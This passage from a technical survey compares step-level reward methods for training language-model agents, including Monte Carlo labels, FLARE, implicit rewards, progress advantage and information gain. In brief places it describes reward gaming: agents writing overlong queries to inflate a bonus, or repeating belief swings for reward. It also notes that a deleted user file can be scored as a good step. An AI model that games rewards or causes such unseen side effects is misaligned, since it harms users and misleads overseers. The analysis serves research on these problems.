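| Xi and colleagues | TextCraft | Qwen2.5-3B | 43.3 (search with outcome model) | 56.7 |
| Feng and colleagues | ALFWorld and WebShop | Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7B | GRPO | Gains of more than 12% and 9% |

Choudhury's gain is the largest but the hardest to attribute to step scores. Choudhury compares the trained agent with the starting model and with prompted models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which reached 76.1%, but not with an agent trained for three rounds on the outcome reward alone. The 23-point gain therefore includes whatever ordinary reinforcement learning would have achieved. Feng and colleagues' comparison of GiGPO with GRPO is better suited to isolating the effect of step scores, since both methods learn from the same kind of attempts.

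The best-of-6 baseline for *QLASS* is demanding because it uses the true outcome to choose among six finished attempts, so a perfect scorer of whole attempts could do no better with the same six. *QLASS* beats this baseline by choosing at each step, which can lead the agent to solutions that none of the six attempts contained.

Xi and colleagues also compared two ways of labelling data. The first collected 16 attempts per task and used temporal-difference estimation. The second, a Monte Carlo method, collected one attempt per task and ran 16 continuations from each step. The Monte Carlo method used 1.9 times as many tokens on WebShop and 2.8 times as many on BabyAI. With the largest search, it scored 70.5 on WebShop and 88.3 on BabyAI, compared with 76.0 and 89.8 for temporal-difference estimation. The test sets had only 100 and 90 tasks, so these score differences could be partly chance,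 and the difference in token use is clearer. On BabyAI, even a simple baseline that copies each attempt's final reward to all its steps scored 89.1.

### Written diagnoses as rewards

A generative reward model writes an assessment of each step, and a fixed rule converts that assessment into a number. *FLARE* (2026) does this for agents that repair software. For each failed attempt, a language model reads the record alongside the reference solution and the failing tests. It traces the failure back to the step where the mistake began, then rates each step as safe, trivial or critical. Flawed steps also get an explanation and one or more of 16 error types. An agent in use has no reference solution, so another pass rewrites the explanations using only what was visible at the time. The method also uses Monte Carlo labelling, inserting errors into successful attempts and rerunning the rest of each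 attempt. An error counts as critical if too few reruns recover from it.

A small model, Qwen3.5-4B, learns to write these diagnoses from the attempt so far. Human experts and GPT-5 audited 608 diagnoses and found the wrong severity in 6% of them. *FLARE* calculates a reward by scoring safe steps positively and flawed steps negatively, based on how often reruns succeed after steps of that kind. It then gives more weight to late steps, rare actions and repeated errors. These weights reflect preferences about good work, so the reward isn't an estimate of V or Q.

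*FLARE* compares sparse and dense rewards using two agents that differed only in the reward. Both had the same starting model, training data, number of attempts and optimizer. The table gives the percentage of software tasks each agent solved.

| Benchmark | Pass/fail reward | Pass/fail reward plus step scores |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 57.40 | 60.20 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 27.63 | 31.60 |
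| SWE-bench Multilingual | 42.00 | 44.67 |
| SWE-Compass | 24.05 | 28.50 |
| Average | 37.77 | 41.24 |

*FLARE* averages the step scores over the whole attempt, adds this average to the pass/fail reward and then applies GRPO, so every token in an attempt still gets the same advantage. Its average gain of 3.5 points, with improvements on all four benchmarks, is good evidence that the extra reward helped, but it is not evidence for crediting individual steps.

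The step scores instead help rank attempts that have the same outcome. If all eight attempts to fix a bug fail, ordinary GRPO provides no training signal, whereas *FLARE* can favour the failures with fewer serious errors. The step scores are then the only source of differences within the group. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, even tiny differences between the eight scores produce advantages as large as those between successes and failures. Errors by the reward model can therefore have a large effect on groups that have no successful attempt to counter them.

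When the reward model finds a critical error while an agent is working, *FLARE* can also show the agent the diagnosis before its next action. On tasks the agent had failed at first, one guided attempt succeeded 14.1% of the time, compared with 7.8% for one fresh attempt and 13.7% for the best of five.

### Actions that cannot be undone

Monte Carlo labels can handle irreversible actions inside a simulator. If an agent buys the wrong item and the task ends, no continuation can succeed, so the label is zero. Outside a simulator, a developer cannot unsend an email and rerun the task to see what else might have happened. Of the 42 methods that Zhang examined in full, 19 explicitly addressed limited replay. Methods that learn from complete attempts don't need to restart in the middle of a task, but GiGPO still needs many attempts from the same starting state. The agent also has to make an irreversible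 mistake before any of these methods can learn from outcomes how harmful it is.

The labels reflect only the harm that the final test detects. If an agent deletes a user's file and still completes the task, the deletion may be labeled a good step.

Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, calculate labels instead of sampling them. They use puzzles and logistics problems with fully specified rules, so a planning program can determine whether the goal is still reachable after an action. An action gets 0 if it is impossible, 0.25 if it leads to a dead end, 0.5 if the agent will have to backtrack, 0.75 if it is valid but not optimal, and 1 if it is optimal. These labels have no sampling error, but they don't rank actions as a value function would. A dead end scores higher than an impossible command, even though the dead end makes success impossible and the command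 often changes nothing, like the second "go to shelf 3" in the vase attempt. Pisano and Navigli use the labels to find errors in written reasoning, but an agent trained directly on them could learn to prefer dead ends to commands that have no effect.

### Labels from an earlier agent

A Monte Carlo label estimates how likely the model that continued the task is to succeed from a given step, so it may become less accurate for the agent as training changes it. Wang and colleagues tested a reward model on 500 MATH problems by having it choose among 256 solutions to each. Before reinforcement learning, it chose the right answer for 37.3% of the problems, compared with 35.1% for a majority vote. After training improved the model that wrote the solutions, the same reward model reached 41.1% and the vote reached 42.3%. They suggest that the original reward model was no longer good enough to supervise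 the stronger model.

In Choudhury's ALFWorld experiments, an agent's success rate fell from 82% to 70% after 400 training steps while its process reward kept rising. Choudhury trained several reward models on different parts of the data to see whether disagreement between them would reveal the problem, but all their scores rose too. To prevent this, Choudhury kept each new agent close to the previous one and retrained the reward model on fresh attempts. The second round produced the largest gain, raising the success rate from 73.9% to 85.8%.

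GiGPO largely avoids outdated labels because it compares attempts from the current round of training. *T2SPO* (2026) uses a fixed prediction model to estimate progress from past successful attempts, but updates the examples it gives the model as training continues. It reports higher success than GRPO on ALFWorld and WebShop.

### Transfer to new tasks

Pisano and Navigli tested how well reward models find the first error in reasoning about different subjects. They used an F1 score, which is high only if a model both locates errors and accepts correct solutions. A model trained on the Math-Shepherd data scored 25.8 out of 100 on mathematics but averaged 4.6 on biology, physics, medicine, chemistry and logic. Adding about a million steps labelled by the planner raised these scores to 43.2 and 18.4. The Math-Shepherd labels measure whether a right answer is still reachable, not where the first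 mistake is, which may explain part of the low score in mathematics. It does not explain why the scores in other subjects were so much lower.

The evidence for agents is narrower. Choudhury and *QLASS* test on unseen tasks, but these come from the same environments as the training tasks. *FLARE* offers a broader test within software repair, where one reward model helped four coding models in two agent frameworks. The guided attempts improved results in all nine programming languages tested, by 1.5 percentage points in C and 7.9 in TypeScript. They helped most when an agent had skipped a check or missed a relevant file, and less when it had misused a software library or drifted from the goal.

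## Can a trained model's own probabilities serve as step rewards?

Reinforcement learning makes some actions more likely, and the size of that change can serve as a score for each step. If training on shopping tasks has made an agent three times as likely to open items that fit the instruction, opening them probably helps. After training, computing the score requires only the probabilities that the trained model and its starting version assign to what the agent wrote, without step labels or reruns.

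### Deriving the score

The derivation assumes a common form of training in which the model pays a penalty for moving away from its starting point. If π is the policy in training and π₀ is the starting model, each step contributes

reward − β × log(π(a | s) / π₀(a | s))

The average of this log-ratio is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are, so researchers call the method KL-regularised reinforcement learning. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty.

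Let Q(s, a) be the expected reward from action a onward, minus any later penalties. In state s, the best policy maximises the average of Q(s, a) − β log(π(a | s) / π₀(a | s)). The solution is

π*(a | s) = π₀(a | s) × exp(Q(s, a) / β) / Z(s)

where Z(s) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives

β log(π*(a | s) / π₀(a | s)) = Q(s, a) − β log Z(s)

Q minus the penalty equals β log Z(s) for every action, so β log Z(s) is the state's value, V(s). Multiplying the log-ratio by β therefore gives the advantage, Q − V.

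The table works through one invented step on a page of search results, with β = 0.1 and natural logarithms. V(s) comes to 0.67.

| Action | Starting probability | Q | Trained probability | 0.1 × log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the right item | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.71 | +0.13 |
| Open the wrong item | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.24 | −0.07 |
| Go to the next page | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.05 | −0.17 |

You can calculate the last column from the two probability columns without knowing Q. If β is unknown, as it usually is for a released model, the scores still have the right order.

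V(s) here is 0.06 lower than the trained policy's average Q of 0.74 because it includes the penalty. The trained policy's own actions therefore score +0.06 on average instead of zero, so a long attempt can get a higher total just by having more steps.

### Learning the ratio from outcomes

Rafailov and colleagues applied this derivation to single tokens. Because the next text is certain, the log-ratio equals the token's reward plus the change in value. Over a whole response the values cancel, leaving

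total reward = V(s0) + sum of β × log-ratios

Two responses to the same prompt have the same V(s0), so the one with the higher total log-ratio has the higher reward. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses by comparing these totals. The trained model therefore provides a score for every token, even though it was trained on whole responses.

In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a language model so that the log-ratio of its probability for a whole solution to a reference model's separated correct solutions from incorrect ones. They then used the log-ratio for each step as that step's reward. On MATH problems, choosing among solutions with the DPO version gave an average accuracy of 50.4%, compared with 47.8% for their own reimplementation of Math-Shepherd. Another version, trained on individual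 solutions instead of pairs, reached 48.4% with about 1/39 of Math-Shepherd's computation. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels did not improve accuracy further.

They also prove that the cumulative log-ratio lies between the average and maximum reward of possible continuations, and so between the soft and hard versions of a Monte Carlo label. But the reward in this proof is the model's own estimate, and the result holds for any two language models, even untrained ones. The proof shows that the step scores are consistent with the model's predictions for complete solutions, but not that those predictions are right.

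Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) identify a related weakness in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*. An outcome label constrains only the total, so the model can divide the credit among the steps in many ways, as with SPA-RL's increments. They instead trained the score at every point in a solution to predict the final outcome. With Qwen3-0.6B, this raised the F1 score for locating errors from 25.4 to 39.1. The difference was much smaller for choosing the best of N finished solutions (25.1% against 28.1%). Good best-of-N results are therefore weak evidence that an implicit model credits the right steps. With an 8B model, the gap in locating errors was also smaller (42.2 against 45.6).

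The derivation also assumes that the trained model is the best policy, but an implicit reward model may not be. Yuan and colleagues' DPO model was their best scorer on average, but its own accuracy at solving MATH problems fell from 45.2% before training to 25.8% after.

Because an implicit model needs only outcome labels, a developer can update it throughout training. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called PRIME. In each round, the policy writes several answers, a program checks them, and the implicit model trains on the results. Its token scores then supplement the outcome reward. After 240 training steps, a 7B model trained with PRIME averaged 41.0% on seven mathematics and coding benchmarks, compared with 36.9% for one trained on outcomes alone. PRIME reached the same training reward as outcome-only training in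 40% of the steps, although each step took 680 seconds instead of 531. Scorers updated during training became more accurate, while a frozen scorer became less accurate as the policy changed.

Gao and colleagues found a smaller effect when they ran PRIME themselves. It scored 0.7 and 0.9 points higher than GRPO on two Qwen models, and 0.3 and 0.6 points lower on two Llama models.

### iStar: scoring whole turns

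*AgentRM* (2025) brought implicit rewards to agents by fitting the log-ratio to the progress rate that the environment reported at the end of each attempt. iStar, the method of Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, instead trains the implicit model alongside the agent. The agent makes eight attempts at a task, and the outcomes sort them into better and worse ones. The implicit model then trains on pairs of attempts with a multi-turn version of DPO:

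loss = −log σ(total for the better attempt − total for the worse attempt)

Here σ is the function that turns a number into a probability, and each total is the sum of the attempt's step scores:

step score = β × log(probability under the implicit model / probability under the previous agent)

iStar gives each turn one score, whereas PRIME scores every token. The reference policy in this ratio is the latest snapshot of the agent, not the original starting model. A positive score therefore means that the implicit model favours the turn more than the agent currently does. iStar normalises the step scores across all turns in the group and adds them to the whole-attempt advantage, with equal weight in the main experiments.

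The table shows success rates averaged over three runs. RLOO is closely related to GRPO and compares each attempt with the average of the others. In VisualSokoban, the agent sees an image of a puzzle and must push boxes onto targets. One bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

| Training method | WebShop | VisualSokoban |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO, outcomes only | 77.4 | 86.3 |
| GRPO, outcomes only | 80.1 | 85.6 |
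| PRIME | 81.5 | not tested |
| GiGPO | 84.1 | 85.9 |
| RLOO with iStar | 86.5 | 91.7 |

iStar's lead over GiGPO on WebShop is small relative to the variation between runs, which was 3.9 points for GiGPO and 2.8 for iStar. Its lead on VisualSokoban is clearer.

iStar also works where states almost never recur, as in SOTOPIA, a set of role-played conversations that GPT-4o grades from 0 to 10. In the hard scenarios, a Llama-3.1-8B agent's score rose from 7.92 with GRPO to 8.06 when it talked to itself, and from 6.68 to 7.16 when it talked to GPT-4o. The paper reports these gains as 14% and 48%, but they are 0.14 and 0.48 points on a ten-point scale, or relative gains of about 2% and 7%.

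One single-run ablation helps isolate the value of crediting individual turns, which *FLARE*'s comparison could not do. RLOO alone reached 76.6% on WebShop. Merging the step scores into the outcome reward raised this to 81.3%, and using them for separate step advantages instead raised it to 89.1%. Scoring each token rather than each turn gave only 82.0%. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) notes that token-level implicit rewards can fit the training data well but often generalise poorly.

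### Rewards and advantages in a random environment

An agent's environment can respond unpredictably, and the log-ratio then no longer recovers the reward. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, give the corrected equation:

reward = β × log-ratio + V(s) − E[V(s′)]

If the next state is certain, E[V(s′)] equals V(s′), and the values cancel when summed over an attempt, as they do for text. If the next state is random, the difference between V(s′) and E[V(s′)] at each step remains in the sum.

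Suppose the agent's only remaining action is to press "pay", and the payment server works half the time. Both models give the action a probability of 1, so the log-ratio is 0 whether the payment succeeds or fails. This is a wrong estimate of the reward, which is 1 or 0, but it is the correct advantage, since Q and V are both 0.5.

The advantage can still be derived when the next state is uncertain, because Q already averages over everything the environment might do. Oh and colleagues call the resulting score progress advantage. iStar, by contrast, trains its total log-ratio to distinguish successes from failures. If one attempt succeeds and another fails only because of the payment server, the training credits whatever else differed between them, although such errors should average out over many pairs.

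Progress advantage is exact only if the trained model is the optimal policy for its KL-regularised objective and is compared with the checkpoint from which that training started. Outsiders can rarely check either condition. Companies seldom release intermediate checkpoints, so Oh and colleagues mostly compare a finished model with its base version, which has had no instruction training. The ratio of the two models' probabilities then also reflects changes in style and format. Even if it were exact, progress advantage would measure the advantage under whatever reward the company used in training, which may differ from success at the current task.

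Many training methods also have no KL penalty and clip each update instead. Oh and colleagues argue that clipping has a similar effect because it keeps the policy close to the reference. But clipping in PPO and GRPO limits how far the policy moves from the one that collected the latest attempts, so a model can still end up far from its starting checkpoint after hundreds of updates. Staying close to that checkpoint would not make the policy optimal either.

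### Tests on finished attempts

Oh and colleagues used progress advantage to score finished attempts, not as a training reward. An agent trained on its own log-ratio would mostly reinforce the changes that earlier training had already made, whereas PRIME and iStar add information from the outcomes of new attempts.

In the first test, Gemma4-4B and Qwen3.5-9B each made eight attempts per task, and each scoring method chose one of the eight. The tasks came from WebShop, the airline part of tau2-bench, BFCLv4 (multi-turn tool calls) and AgentDojo (office, banking and travel tasks). The table gives average success rates in percent. ThinkPRM is a process reward model trained on mathematics, and WildReward is an outcome model trained on conversations with users. Self-Certainty and DeepConf measure how confident the agent was in the words it generated.

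| Choice of attempt | Gemma4-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect choice | 45.4 | 67.5 |
| Progress advantage | 38.8 | 62.1 |
| ThinkPRM-14B | 33.6 | 54.9 |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 30.9 | 52.2 |
| WildReward-8B | 33.1 | 54.8 |
| Self-Certainty | 29.0 | 51.5 |
| DeepConf, last step | 31.4 | 53.2 |
| DeepConf, least confident 10% of steps | 27.4 | 55.8 |
| Mean of the eight attempts | 33.1 | 54.7 |
| One greedy attempt | 33.4 | 54.6 |

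Using progress advantage to choose among eight attempts closed about half the gap between the average attempt's score and the score from always choosing the best one. Most of the gain came from WebShop and the airline tasks. On WebShop, Qwen3.5-9B improved from 26.4% to 42.0%. A single greedy attempt, in which the model always writes its most likely next token, did just as well as progress advantage on BFCLv4. On AgentDojo the greedy attempt did better, scoring 48.5% to progress advantage's 43.3% with Gemma and 94.8% to 91.8% with Qwen.

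In a separate WebShop test with Qwen2.5-7B, progress advantage reached 35% and a reproduction of Xi and colleagues' AgentPRM, trained on WebShop, reached 33%, a difference of two tasks out of 100. Training the scoring model on WebShop with GRPO, and using the model from before that training as the reference, raised progress advantage to 38%.

The second test was to predict which customer-service attempts on tau2-bench had succeeded. The measure, AUROC, is the chance that a random success scores higher than a random failure, so guessing gives 0.5. The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which read the whole conversation.

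| Agent | Airline: progress advantage | Airline: Sonnet 4.6 | Retail: progress advantage | Retail: Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-4B | 0.865 | 0.615 | 0.690 | 0.852 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.720 | 0.726 | 0.678 | 0.899 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.739 | 0.519 | 0.715 | 0.864 |
| Olmo3-7B | 0.799 | 0.715 | 0.664 | 0.656 |

Sonnet was much better on three of the four retail comparisons. The confidence scores averaged 0.58 to 0.67 on airline tasks but 0.43 to 0.45 on retail, so the more confident retail attempts failed slightly more often. The airline results are uncertain because there were only 50 tasks. For Qwen3-14B, which solved 12% of them, the 95% interval for progress advantage ran from 0.44 to 0.96. Oh and colleagues do not claim a statistically significant improvement.

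Progress advantage can also score another model's attempts. Scores from Gemma4-4B and its base version predicted whether Qwen3.5-9B would succeed on airline tasks with an AUROC of 0.754, so a developer could monitor an agent without access to its probabilities. The average scores of successes and failures differed from the start on airline tasks but only near the end on retail tasks, where a warning might come too late to stop a wrong refund.

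The third test used Who&When, a set of 184 failed attempts by teams of agents in which annotators marked the decisive error. Oh and colleagues predicted that the error was the step with the lowest score. None of the methods did well, but on one of the dataset's two parts, progress advantage came close to AgenTracer, a model trained specifically for this task on 2,500 failures.

### The combination rule and the starting checkpoint

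Progress advantage gives a number for each token, and a developer has to combine these into a score for each step and then for the whole attempt. Oh and colleagues tried 25 combinations, such as averaging the tokens in each step and then taking the lowest step score, and reported the best one for each model and benchmark. This favours their method, because the best of 25 noisy results can look good by chance. With 50 airline tasks, one extra success adds two percentage points to the success rate.

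In reply, they fixed one combination for each type of test. Progress advantage still ranked first of eight methods at choosing attempts, though its average rank worsened from 1.50 to 2.44. At predicting failure, it came second to Sonnet, and its average rank worsened from 1.62 to 3.75, only slightly ahead of ThinkPRM-14B at 4.12. Tuning is therefore unlikely to explain its whole advantage in choosing attempts. But they picked the fixed rules using the same benchmarks and report ranks instead of success rates, so the size of the remaining gain is unclear. The paper is also inconsistent about the rule for choosing attempts, which is the mean token and highest step in the text but the last token and last step in a table caption.

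A fairer comparison tested the trained model's log-probability alone and the base model's alone, each with the same choice of 25 combinations. Across the eight failure-prediction settings, the best AUROCs averaged 0.679 for the trained model and 0.695 for the base model, compared with 0.732 for the ratio. Comparing the models adds information, but much of the predictive power was already there before reinforcement learning.

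To test how much the wrong starting checkpoint hurts results, Oh and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on Sokoban puzzles themselves, so they knew the right checkpoint. They then used progress advantage, averaged over tokens and steps, to choose among 128 attempts at each of 64 puzzles. With the right checkpoint, it picked a successful attempt for every puzzle that had one. With the base model, Qwen2.5-3B, it beat a random choice by only 4.1 points. Blending the weights of the base and final models recovered about 60% of the difference. The main tests mostly relied on base models, so a company with its own intermediate checkpoints might get better results.

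They repeated the experiment on FrozenLake, a game in which each move goes as intended only 80% of the time. All three reference models did better than random choice by similar amounts, but none came close to perfect choice. This fits the theory, since an advantage leaves out luck, which decides many of these games.

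## Do confidence, entropy and information gain show progress?

Progress advantage compares probabilities from two models, while intrinsic signals usually need only the agent's own. Confidence and entropy measure how sure the agent is, whether or not it is right. Information gain measures how likely the agent is to give the correct answer, so it requires a reference answer.

### How sure the agent is

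Before it writes a token, a language model gives every token j in its vocabulary a probability p(j). With a vocabulary of M tokens, three common measures of certainty are:

entropy = −Σ p(j) log p(j)

self-certainty = −(1/M) Σ log(M × p(j))

DeepConf token confidence = −(1/k) Σ log p(j), over the k most likely tokens

Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. Self-certainty is the KL divergence between an even spread and the model's actual distribution, so it rises as the model concentrates its probability on fewer tokens. DeepConf uses a similar measure but includes only the top few candidate tokens. Developers average these numbers over a step or an attempt, or pick out the least confident stretch.

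These scores track value only if a more certain agent is more likely to succeed. Suppose an agent has to name an author and is unsure which of two people with similar names is the right one. It opens a page about one of them and becomes 95% sure that person is the author. The table treats each name as a single token and ignores all others.

| | Before | After a page about the right person | After a page about the wrong person |
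|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Entropy | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Self-certainty | 0 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| DeepConf (k = 2) | 0.69 | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| Information gain | – | +0.64 | −2.30 |

Confidence, entropy and information gain depend on the shape of the probability distribution, not on which answer has the high probability, so they improve by the same amount whether the agent is right or wrong. They can still be useful if an agent tends to be sure when it is right, but they were weak predictors of success in Oh and colleagues' tests on customer-service tasks.

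These scores also have trouble ranking actions. They are computed from the model's distribution over possible next tokens, which is fixed before the model picks one, so every token it might pick gets the same score. When the agent in the vase example writes "go to shelf" and then a number, 5 and 6 score equally. Any difference between the two actions' scores has to come from the tokens that follow.

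CARL, a training method for agents, instead uses entropy to choose which steps to update. If an agent chooses between two actions whose Q-values differ by d, and takes one with probability p, the variance of the advantage is p(1 − p) × d². At p = 0.99 this is about 25 times smaller than at p = 0.5, so training on the step teaches the agent little on average, and skipping it can save effort. But the agent may be 99% sure of the wrong action, and a rule that skips low-entropy steps will then skip the mistake. High entropy doesn't show that a choice matters either. An agent facing three unopened cupboards may be undecided because they are equally good guesses.

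Other methods use entropy to decide where to branch into several continuations. In *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) object that this can use up attempts on branches that are uncertain but unpromising.

### Information gain

The information gain of a turn is the rise in the log-probability of the correct answer:

gain = log p(gold answer | history after the turn) − log p(gold answer | history before the turn)

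Suppose the probability of the gold answer starts at 0.05 and moves to 0.20, 0.18 and 0.60 over three searches.

| Search | Probability before and after | Change in probability | Gain | This gain plus all later gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 → 0.20 | +0.15 | +1.39 | 2.48 |
| 2 | 0.20 → 0.18 | −0.02 | −0.11 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 0.18 → 0.60 | +0.42 | +1.20 | 1.20 |

Search 1 has the largest gain because it quadruples the probability, although search 3 adds nearly three times as many percentage points. The logarithm gives more weight to increases from a low starting probability. If the agent had to answer immediately, its chance of success would equal the probability, so the change in V would equal the change in probability.

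Both versions measure the value of answering now, even though an agent normally has more searches to make. If the question is who directed a certain prize-winning film, finding the title may barely raise the probability of the director's name, even though it makes the next search easy. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), which trains models to ask users clarifying questions, therefore adds a lookahead term to the immediate gain. The method samples several continuations after each question and averages their returns, which brings back some of the computation required for Monte Carlo labelling.

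*Information Gain-based Policy Optimization* (IGPO; Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) trains search agents on information gain. After each search, IGPO inserts the gold answer as if the agent were about to give it and averages the log-probability of the answer's tokens. The final turn is scored on how well the agent's answer matches the gold one. IGPO normalises the gains and the final scores separately within the group of attempts, then credits each turn with its own reward plus all later ones. Computing the gains adds less than 0.02% to training-step time, because a single pass through the model can score every turn.

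Adding up later rewards makes a turn's reward depend on later turns as well as its own effect. In the example, search 2 made the correct answer slightly less likely, but before normalisation it still receives +1.10 because search 3 made that answer more likely. The sum for any turn is the log-probability of the correct answer at the end minus its log-probability before that turn, as in potential-based shaping. However, IGPO does not subtract the final potential, so an agent keeps the reward for finding good evidence even if it then answers wrongly. *TIPS* measures the rise in likelihood with a separate teacher model and uses potential-based shaping to leave the best policy unchanged.

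The table shows the average word-overlap score (F1, out of 100) on seven question sets, for agents that searched Google for up to ten turns.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only (GRPO) | 32.3 | 51.9 |
| Information gain only | 34.6 | 53.5 |
| Both (IGPO) | 48.9 | 60.2 |

These are large improvements, but two later papers that ran IGPO as a baseline found much smaller gains or none. *Self-Induced Outcome Potential* (Hu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that IGPO matched the gold answer exactly on 36.9% of questions with a 4B model, against 37.1% for GRPO, and on 40.1% with an 8B model, against 38.8%. *PAIR* (Kim, In and colleagues, 2026) reports that IGPO gained about 1.5 and 0.7 points over outcome rewards on two sets of tool-use tasks, well within the variation between runs. The models, tasks and measures differed, so these results don't contradict the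 original ones, but IGPO's advantage depends on the setting.

The method also relies on each question having one right answer. One question in Wang and colleagues' training data is who wrote *Childhood*, a title several authors have used. The agent found Nathalie Sarraute, who wrote a book of that name, but the gold answer was someone else, so the turn received a gain of −0.81.

### Comparing real documents with random ones

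An IGPO turn contains reasoning, a query and the documents that come back, and the gain covers all of them. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *IG-Search*, try to isolate the query. They compare the log-probability of the gold answer given the real documents with its average given three sets of documents from other questions:

gain = log p(gold answer | real documents) − average of log p(gold answer | random documents)

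The method swaps the agent's summary of the documents along with the documents themselves, and applies the resulting bonus or penalty only to the query's tokens. In Zhang's terms, its declared alternative is a search that returns something irrelevant.

Liang and colleagues found that a gain reward raised a 3B agent's accuracy across seven question sets from 40.3% to 43.0% when it compared the retrieved documents with random ones. When it compared them with no documents, accuracy stayed at 40.3%. They suggest that removing the documents also shortens the text, which shifts the probabilities for reasons unrelated to the search.

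A good search can still get a negative score. In one reported example, an agent asked when the Eiffel Tower was completed searches for exactly that and finds a page that mentions 1887, 1889 and the World's Fair. The model could already answer correctly without the search, and the extra dates lower its confidence. The log-probability of "1889", the correct answer, is −0.42 with the real page and −0.18 with random ones, so the gain is −0.24.

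They therefore set gains between −0.5 and 0.5 to zero and multiply larger negative gains by 0.1. With full-strength penalties, the agent learned to search less and accuracy fell to 39.1%, worse than with no gain reward. They also divide each bonus by the length of the query, because otherwise the agent wrote abnormally long queries to get a larger bonus.

The signal is most useful when every attempt at a question fails, as happened for 58% of questions at the start of training. In one such case, an agent's search for the 1994 Best Picture winner returned a page naming Robert Zemeckis, the director it had been asked to identify, but the agent answered with the film's producer. Another attempt at the same question began with the query "best picture movies" and found nothing useful. GRPO gives both attempts zero advantage, but their opening queries had gains of 1.58 and 0.08, respectively.

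### Is a high gain a sign of progress?

*CIGPO* (Dou, 2026) trains an agent to choose which documents to read from a fixed pool, and computes information gain with a frozen copy of the starting model. Across 3,972 attempts, the total gain averaged 4.06 when the answer was correct and 2.10 when it was wrong. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar gap while training with IGPO, and used the gain to decide which partial attempts to continue.

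Dou warns that easier questions may explain the difference. If a document states the answer plainly, reading it will produce a large gain and the agent will probably answer correctly, regardless of how well it chose what to read. Correct attempts also had slightly more turns to accumulate gain (an average of 1.5, against 1.3). Comparing attempts at the same question would remove the effect of difficulty, but the averages pool all questions.

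CIGPO's training result doesn't settle the question either. The agent trained with CIGPO reached an F1 of 0.518, while the one trained with GRPO peaked at 0.430 and then collapsed into unreadable output. Every attempt then received the same formatting penalty, so GRPO could not recover. Dou suggests that any step reward with enough variation might have prevented this. Each group contained only two attempts, which makes identical rewards much more likely. Each method was also run only once.

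*Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (Auzina, Strüber and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test. Its agents play Twenty Questions, asking yes-or-no questions to find a secret word. The reward, called ΔBelief, is the change in the log-probability that the agent assigns to the secret word. Before training on this reward, the researchers sampled eight questions at each turn, simulated the replies and kept the question with the largest ΔBelief. This raised the success rate for all three models tested. The eight questions share the same secret word and history, so an easier word cannot explain the improvement.

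But this selection can reward luck, as with the vase on shelf 6. If one of the eight questions happens to name the secret word, the simulated "yes" gives it a very high score, even if it was a poor question given what the agent knew.

A 4B model trained with ΔBelief found the word in 33.7% of games, compared with 24.4% after GRPO on whole attempts and 13.3% before reinforcement learning. It also did better than the GRPO agent on games and customer-service tasks it had not trained on.

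Auzina and colleagues ignore negative changes because including them made training less stable. As a result, the rewards no longer telescope. An agent whose belief moves from 0.20 to 0.18 and back has made no progress but earns 0.11, and it could repeat this. Penalties for extra turns and repeated questions reduce the incentive to do so, as does a low weight on ΔBelief. Training collapsed when the weight was 0.5 or more.

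### Working without a gold answer

The intrinsic signals differ in what they need, and so in where a developer can use them.

| Signal | What it needs | Can it score an agent in use? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty, DeepConf, entropy | The agent's token probabilities | Yes |
| IGPO, IG-Search, CIGPO, ΔBelief | The gold answer to every training task | No |
| *TIPS* | The gold answer and a teacher model | No |
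| Self-Induced Outcome Potential | Several attempts at the same task and a model that compares answers | Only if the agent repeats the task |
| *InfoPO* | The agent's probabilities with and without the latest feedback | Yes |
| PAIR | Step labels once, then access to the agent's internal activations | Yes |

Hu and colleagues replace the gold answer with the agent's own answers. The agent attempts a question several times, and a language-inference model groups final answers that mean the same thing. Each group gets a weight based on its share of the attempts and on how well the retrieved documents support it. A turn's reward is then

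weight of the attempt's own answer group × rise in the log-probability of that group's answers

Each attempt is thus scored on its progress towards the answer it eventually gave, even if that answer is wrong. Suppose five of eight attempts agree on a wrong answer and three find the right one. Without the adjustment for evidence, the weights are 0.625 and 0.375. If the probability of the attempt's own answer rises from 0.05 to 0.60 in both cases, the wrong attempts receive 1.55 in total and the right ones 0.93. The adjustment multiplies each weight by an exponential of its evidence score, so the right answer comes out ahead only if its evidence score is higher by more than log(5/3), or about 0.51. The score may not be that much higher if the agent keeps finding the same misleading page.

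In their experiments, the method averaged 36.0% exact matches with the 4B model. The best existing method without gold answers reached 35.3%, and GRPO with gold answers reached 37.1%. Removing the evidence adjustment lowered the result to 34.7%. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* also groups the model's outputs by meaning, but still uses final-answer correctness in training.

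*InfoPO* (2026) hides the latest feedback from the agent and measures how much this changes the probability of the action the agent took next. It doesn't use answers. A clarifying question scores well if the user's reply affected what the agent did. This measures influence rather than progress, since a misleading reply can change the agent's next action as much as a helpful one.

### Reading the agent's activations

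A language model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, contain some information about whether its output is correct. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to extract this information. Kim and colleagues found that these probes become unreliable once an agent has made a mistake.

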